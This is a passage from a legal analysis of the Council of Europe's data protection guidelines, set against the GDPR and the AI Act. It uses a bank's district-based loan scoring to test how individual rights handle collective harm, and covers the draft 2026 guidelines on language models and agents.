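The EU's influence on the Council of Europe's data protection treaty is easier to document. The T-PD agreed its proposals for modernising the treaty in November 2012, ten months after the Commission published its draft of the GDPR. A special committee finished the work in June 2016, two months after the EU adopted the final regulation.

De Hert and Papakonstantinou identify several features of Convention 108+ that follow EU law. EU law has included consent as a legal ground for processing data since 1995. The 1981 treaty did not mention it, but Convention 108+ does. Convention 108+ also distinguishes between organisations that decide how to use data and those that process data for them, and exempts purely household activities. Its explanatory report adds other legal grounds from the GDPR, such as fulfilling a contract.

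The two scholars do not regard all of this as progress. They had earlier urged the Council of Europe to be more careful about following the EU, because the Council's treaty also serves countries outside Europe. They doubt that consent can protect people against Big Data, since users face more requests than they can handle and rarely understand the technical details. They also think the treaty differs from the GDPR in places. In their reading, its right to learn the reasoning behind data processing is broader than the GDPR's right of access, because it extends beyond automated decisions.

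EU law also influenced the facial recognition guidelines. The T-PD cites Article 9 of the GDPR as an example of a law that prohibits biometric processing in principle and permits it by exception. It also advises public authorities not to rely on consent, because citizens are in a weaker position. The GDPR's recitals had made the same point in 2016, although ALLAI called the advice "unexpected but welcome". If a passage in the AI Act resembles the guidelines, both may therefore derive from the GDPR.

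### Which rules apply now

The Article 5 bans compared above have applied since 2 February 2025. In 2026, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July (the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The amendment withdrew nothing already in force and raised the number of bans from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the Act. The two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

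The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on AI* by the law firm Cobalt. An organisation such as an insurer that uses emotion recognition where the Act allows it must therefore already tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, with some exceptions for law enforcement.

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the other obligations on the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include emotion recognition and remote biometric identification. The general duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights, set out in Article 27, should start on that date too, because it is in the same chapter of the Act. Police who want to use live facial recognition need the assessment sooner, because Article 5 makes it a condition for using the exceptions to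 the ban.

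## Judging guidelines built on individual rights against risks to groups and society

Data protection law gives rights, such as access and objection, to people whose data is processed. In large-scale analytics, an organisation looks for patterns in many people's records, sorts those people into categories, and then treats each new person according to their category. It can therefore harm everyone in a category while handling each person's data lawfully. Critics argue that guidelines built on individual rights cannot prevent this.

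### A district with a bad score

Suppose 80 of a bank's 1,000 past borrowers in one district of a city defaulted, a rate of 8%, compared with 4% in the rest of the city. The bank's scoring system therefore adds two percentage points to the interest rate of every applicant who lives in that district. One applicant, Nadia, has never missed a payment. The bank needs her address for the loan, told her why it wanted it, and recorded it correctly.

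If Nadia asks for access to her data, she can learn that her address raised her rate, and Convention 108+ would also entitle her to the reasoning behind the score. She cannot see her neighbours' files, so she may never discover that the whole district pays more. Her right to correction does not help, because her address is accurate and an estimated 8% risk of default is not false even if she repays in full.

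Consent lets her choose between accepting the score and going without the loan. If the bank relied on past borrowers' consent to use their records, they might be able to withdraw them, but removing one reliable borrower's record would raise the default rate only from 8.00% to 8.01%. The people whose records produced the score are not necessarily the people it now disadvantages.

Objecting could help Nadia more, because a member of staff might review her file and give her the ordinary rate. But if 5,000 other households in the district each have a €10,000 loan, they will still pay an extra €1 million a year between them. The higher rate may push some of them into default, and the bank will then treat those defaults as proof that the score was right.

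If most residents belong to an ethnic minority, they may have a claim for indirect discrimination, but if they are simply poor, they often will not. A data protection authority can also investigate the bank without waiting for a complaint and order changes that benefit every customer. To order changes, however, it must first find a breach of data protection law, and the bank in this example may not have committed one.

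De Hert and Papakonstantinou go further, concluding that the individual-rights perspective leaves both Convention 108+ and the GDPR unfit for the collective problems of Big Data, even with authorities to enforce the rules. They reason that analytics uses people's behaviour to define social categories useful to whoever controls the data, and is not concerned with individuals as such. They present this as the agreed view of experts, citing three works, including a collection on group privacy, but do not test it against a case. The bank example supports them on access, consent and objection. "Unfit" is less fair to the authorities, which can act for a whole population once they find a breach.

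### What the 2017 and 2019 guidelines add

The committee knew about this problem when it wrote the Big Data guidelines. In the introduction, it noted that analysts can predict the behaviour of groups and communities, and concluded that rule-makers should consider the "collective dimension" of the risks. It also advised them not to treat control over data as something only individuals exercise. A footnote widens the definition of personal data to include information that an organisation uses to single people out and make decisions about them from a group profile. Under this definition, the district's default rate would count as personal data once the bank had applied it to Nadia.

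Several of the committee's recommendations would also make the bank look beyond Nadia's case. Before launching the system, the bank would assess its social and ethical impact as well as its legal impact. Where technically feasible, it would run a simulation on a limited amount of data, which should show that one district pays more than the others. Governments would encourage the bank to involve the groups affected. The bank would then publish the results, with any legally protected secrets in an annex that only the authority could read. Residents and journalists could then compare districts, which Nadia's access request did not allow. If there were signs of discrimination, the bank would have to show that none had occurred.

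For cases with a high impact on ethical values, the committee suggested an independent ethics committee. But the bank itself assesses whether the impact is high, and even then the guidelines say only that it "could" set up such a committee or use an existing one. Residents might be consulted and still have no power to stop the system. The guidelines also do not say what the bank should do if the scoring is lawful but bad for the district.

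The bank should consult the data protection authority when its processing may significantly affect the rights of the people whose data it holds. Harm to a neighbourhood is not a separate reason to consult it. De Hert and Papakonstantinou accurately write that the committee wanted to make the system of individual rights more effective, "no less, no more".

The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence and data protection* (2019) widen the assessment to cover the functioning of democracies and social and ethical values. According to de Hert and Papakonstantinou, the committee asked developers and service providers to carry out social and ethical impact assessments alongside the usual data protection ones, publish the results online, and monitor their algorithms for as long as they are in use. It also encouraged assessments that involve the people affected.

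The guidelines' tasks for governments include changing their procurement rules. De Hert and Papakonstantinou welcome this because the GDPR applies to companies directly and, in their view, leaves the state out. Procurement is well suited to collective problems. A city that buys software to rank districts for housing repairs can require equal treatment of districts in the contract, which no tenant could achieve with an access request.

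Mantelero explained the rationale for this approach in the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2018), the report behind the 2019 guidelines. In his account, European data protection began as an effort to make policy makers consider the harmful consequences of new technology. He concluded that governments should encourage developers to design products around the values in Convention 108, rather than leave the direction of AI to market forces and large technology companies. On this view, assessing social effects would return data protection to its original purpose.

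It is difficult to decide whose values count. The 2017 guidelines concede that prescriptive ethical guidance may be problematic because so much depends on context, and they point to human rights charters as the source of common values. Charters give a company a firmer basis than its own opinion, but the rights in them belong mainly to individuals. For example, although a charter can rule out discrimination by ethnicity, it is much less help to the bank in deciding how much more it may fairly charge borrowers in a poor district.

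### "Must" for individuals, "should" for society

De Hert and Papakonstantinou find that the 2019 guidelines use "must" for the rights of the people whose data AI uses and "should" for the wider interests of society. They regard this as a strength because soft law can add the "should" that the treaty lacks. They also expect the resilience of both Convention 108+ and the GDPR to depend partly on how well such guidance works.

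The guidelines' wording does not consistently favour individuals over society. De Hert and Papakonstantinou say that AI "must" allow people meaningful control over their data, but the passage they quote in a footnote says "should" and also covers effects on society. The 2017 guidelines use "shall" for considering social and ethical impact, but only "should" for giving people the reasoning behind a decision when they request it.

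No guideline is binding, whichever verb it uses, so it matters more whether a law backs it. A statute backs Nadia's request for her data, but there may be none that covers how the bank's prices affect the district. The indirect effect that de Hert and Papakonstantinou describe comes from enforcing such statutes, so it should be weakest for the recommendations that answer the criticism by going beyond individual rights.

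The 2021 recommendation on profiling shows that governments were willing to mention groups in a text that ranks above the guidelines. Its general principles reject profiling that discriminates against groups or communities, or that undermines democracy. The concern about collective risk remained after the negotiations, but finding out how much governments removed would require comparing the final text with the proposals in Frénay and Poullet's 2019 report, which preceded it.

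### Language models and agents

The committee's next AI project concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In June 2025 it endorsed a report by two outside experts (Council of Europe, *Committee of Convention 108*, 2025). The experts, Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025), note in *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* that the opinions are their own and not necessarily official policy.

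Much of what the draft guidelines describe is harm to identifiable people. According to PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026), an article in the advertising trade press, one case is a German journalist who had reported on criminal trials for years. Microsoft's chatbot falsely connected the journalist to the crimes because the journalist's name had appeared so often in articles about them. The guidelines also explain how models memorise personal data. A model reproduces a passage that occurs ten times in its training data about 1,000 times more often than one that occurs once. Interviews conducted for the guidelines with organisations in the industry found that several companies treated data security as if it were the whole of privacy.

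The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), dated 12 May, separate the risks of a model from those of the system that a company builds around it. For example, the model may have memorised someone's address, while the system may record every conversation or pass data to another service. The guidelines cover these risks from the collection of training data to everyday use. In *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons reads the draft as a "structured warning" that many common design choices fit badly with data protection principles.

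The May draft is firmer than the 2017 guidelines in one respect. It says that an assessment does not make processing legitimate, and that an organisation may have to conclude that it should not start the processing, or should stop it. However, the bank would have to stop only if the processing were incompatible with the Convention, which would still require a breach of a duty under data protection law.

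A revised draft of 26 August has a section on agents, AI systems that choose a sequence of steps and carry them out with other software. PPC Land reports that, under this draft, organisations should keep an inventory of every model, tool and data store an agent uses. They should give the agent only the access its task requires, and keep permission to read data separate from permission to change or delete it. Before an agent does something significant or irreversible, a person with real authority to stop it should review the action. The drafters also warn organisations not to treat a model's written reasoning as a reliable record of how it reached a decision.

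The August draft divides a system's life into six stages, ending with significant modification and decommissioning. Under the draft, a company that retires an agent should revoke its permissions so that connected services stop processing data. Organisations should also test the complete system, including for errors that spread between agents. These tests address risks from the system as a whole, not just from a single record or decision, but their purpose is still to protect the people whose data the system processes.

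The committee has made less progress on harm to society, and in one respect it has gone backwards. The May draft mentions democracy, public discourse and trust in its introduction. After describing the risks at each stage, however, it states that broader systemic and societal harms need "a different kind of scrutiny", and a footnote refers readers to a guidance note on freedom of expression by another Council of Europe committee. In 2017 the T-PD had included social and ethical impact in the organisation's own assessment. PPC Land's account of the August version mentions no new rules on harm to communities or public debate, although an article for advertisers might well have left them out.

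An example in the May draft shows why the omission matters. The draft cites research in which language models simulated the 2024 US presidential election from public demographic data and social surveys. A campaign could use such a simulation to decide which districts to ignore, without holding a file on any voter there. The draft acknowledges that predictions can significantly affect people "even where direct identification is absent", but a voter who asked the campaign for access to their data would receive none.

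### A draft that adds no obligations

According to the August draft, as quoted by PPC Land, the guidelines "neither create new rights nor impose obligations additional to those arising under" Convention 108+. This could help the guidelines in court, because a lawyer can present the advice on agents as an explanation of what the treaty already requires, and a company cannot dismiss it as optional.

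The impact assessment required by Article 10 of Convention 108+ concerns the rights and freedoms of the people whose data an organisation processes. If the guidelines add nothing to that duty, they cannot oblige a company to protect a district or an election for its own sake. Convention 108+ is also not yet in force, so the duty does not yet bind anyone in countries without the GDPR or a similar national law.

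The committee planned its first full reading of the text for June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *65th meeting of the Bureau of the Committee of Convention 108*. Delegations at that plenary had until 25 June to send comments, and the committee scheduled further discussion for the autumn. The Council of Europe report on the meeting gives November as the target for adopting a separate text on neuroscience, but gives no target for the text on language models. The committee could still have adopted the guidelines at the November plenary, but no public record of its decision had been found as of 5 December 2026, so the August version should be treated as a draft.

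### Systemic risk and the committee's mandate

The AI Act has binding rules on "systemic risk", but uses the term more narrowly than the critics do. It refers to risks from the most capable general-purpose models (models that can perform many different tasks) when those risks could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 51, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model is among the most capable if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

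Under Article 55, the developer must test such a model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties began on 2 August 2025 and apply whether or not anyone can identify a victim or any personal data. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The T-PD's draft covers many more systems, including small ones, but it sets no penalties of its own and always focuses on the people whose data are involved.

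Neither set of rules would help Nadia's neighbours much. A bank can score loans with a simple statistical model that falls far below the Article 51 threshold. The AI Act provision that comes closest to helping them is the Article 27 assessment, which will at least require lenders to identify the groups affected.

Whether the T-PD could take on a systemic risk depends on whether the risk comes from processing personal data. The committee's task is to improve the application of a treaty that protects individuals when organisations process their personal data. A model may help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid without processing any personal data, and a data protection committee has neither the mandate nor the obvious expertise to deal with that. The bank's scoring system is within its remit because the harm to the district comes directly from processing personal data.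 The committee claimed responsibility for such harms in 2017, and nothing in the treaty has since removed it. Political manipulation is only sometimes within the remit, since a campaign may target voters through their personal profiles or may need no data about them.

The Council of Europe now has another body for the wider questions, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies, which first met in April 2026. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) describes the committee as the custodian of the Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. Unlike the AI Act, the treaty does not sort AI systems into levels of risk. The journal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* finds that negotiators lowered the level of protection during the talks, but argues that the lack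 of risk categories does not necessarily weaken the obligations.

This division of labour explains why the T-PD might leave societal harm to others in 2026, though it did not in 2017, before the Council of Europe had an AI treaty. The drafters say their guidance can feed into HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For now, the arrangement leaves a gap, because the Framework Convention is not in force and HUDERIA is not binding. In June the T-PD asked its secretariat to look for ways to work with the new steering committee and to report back in November.
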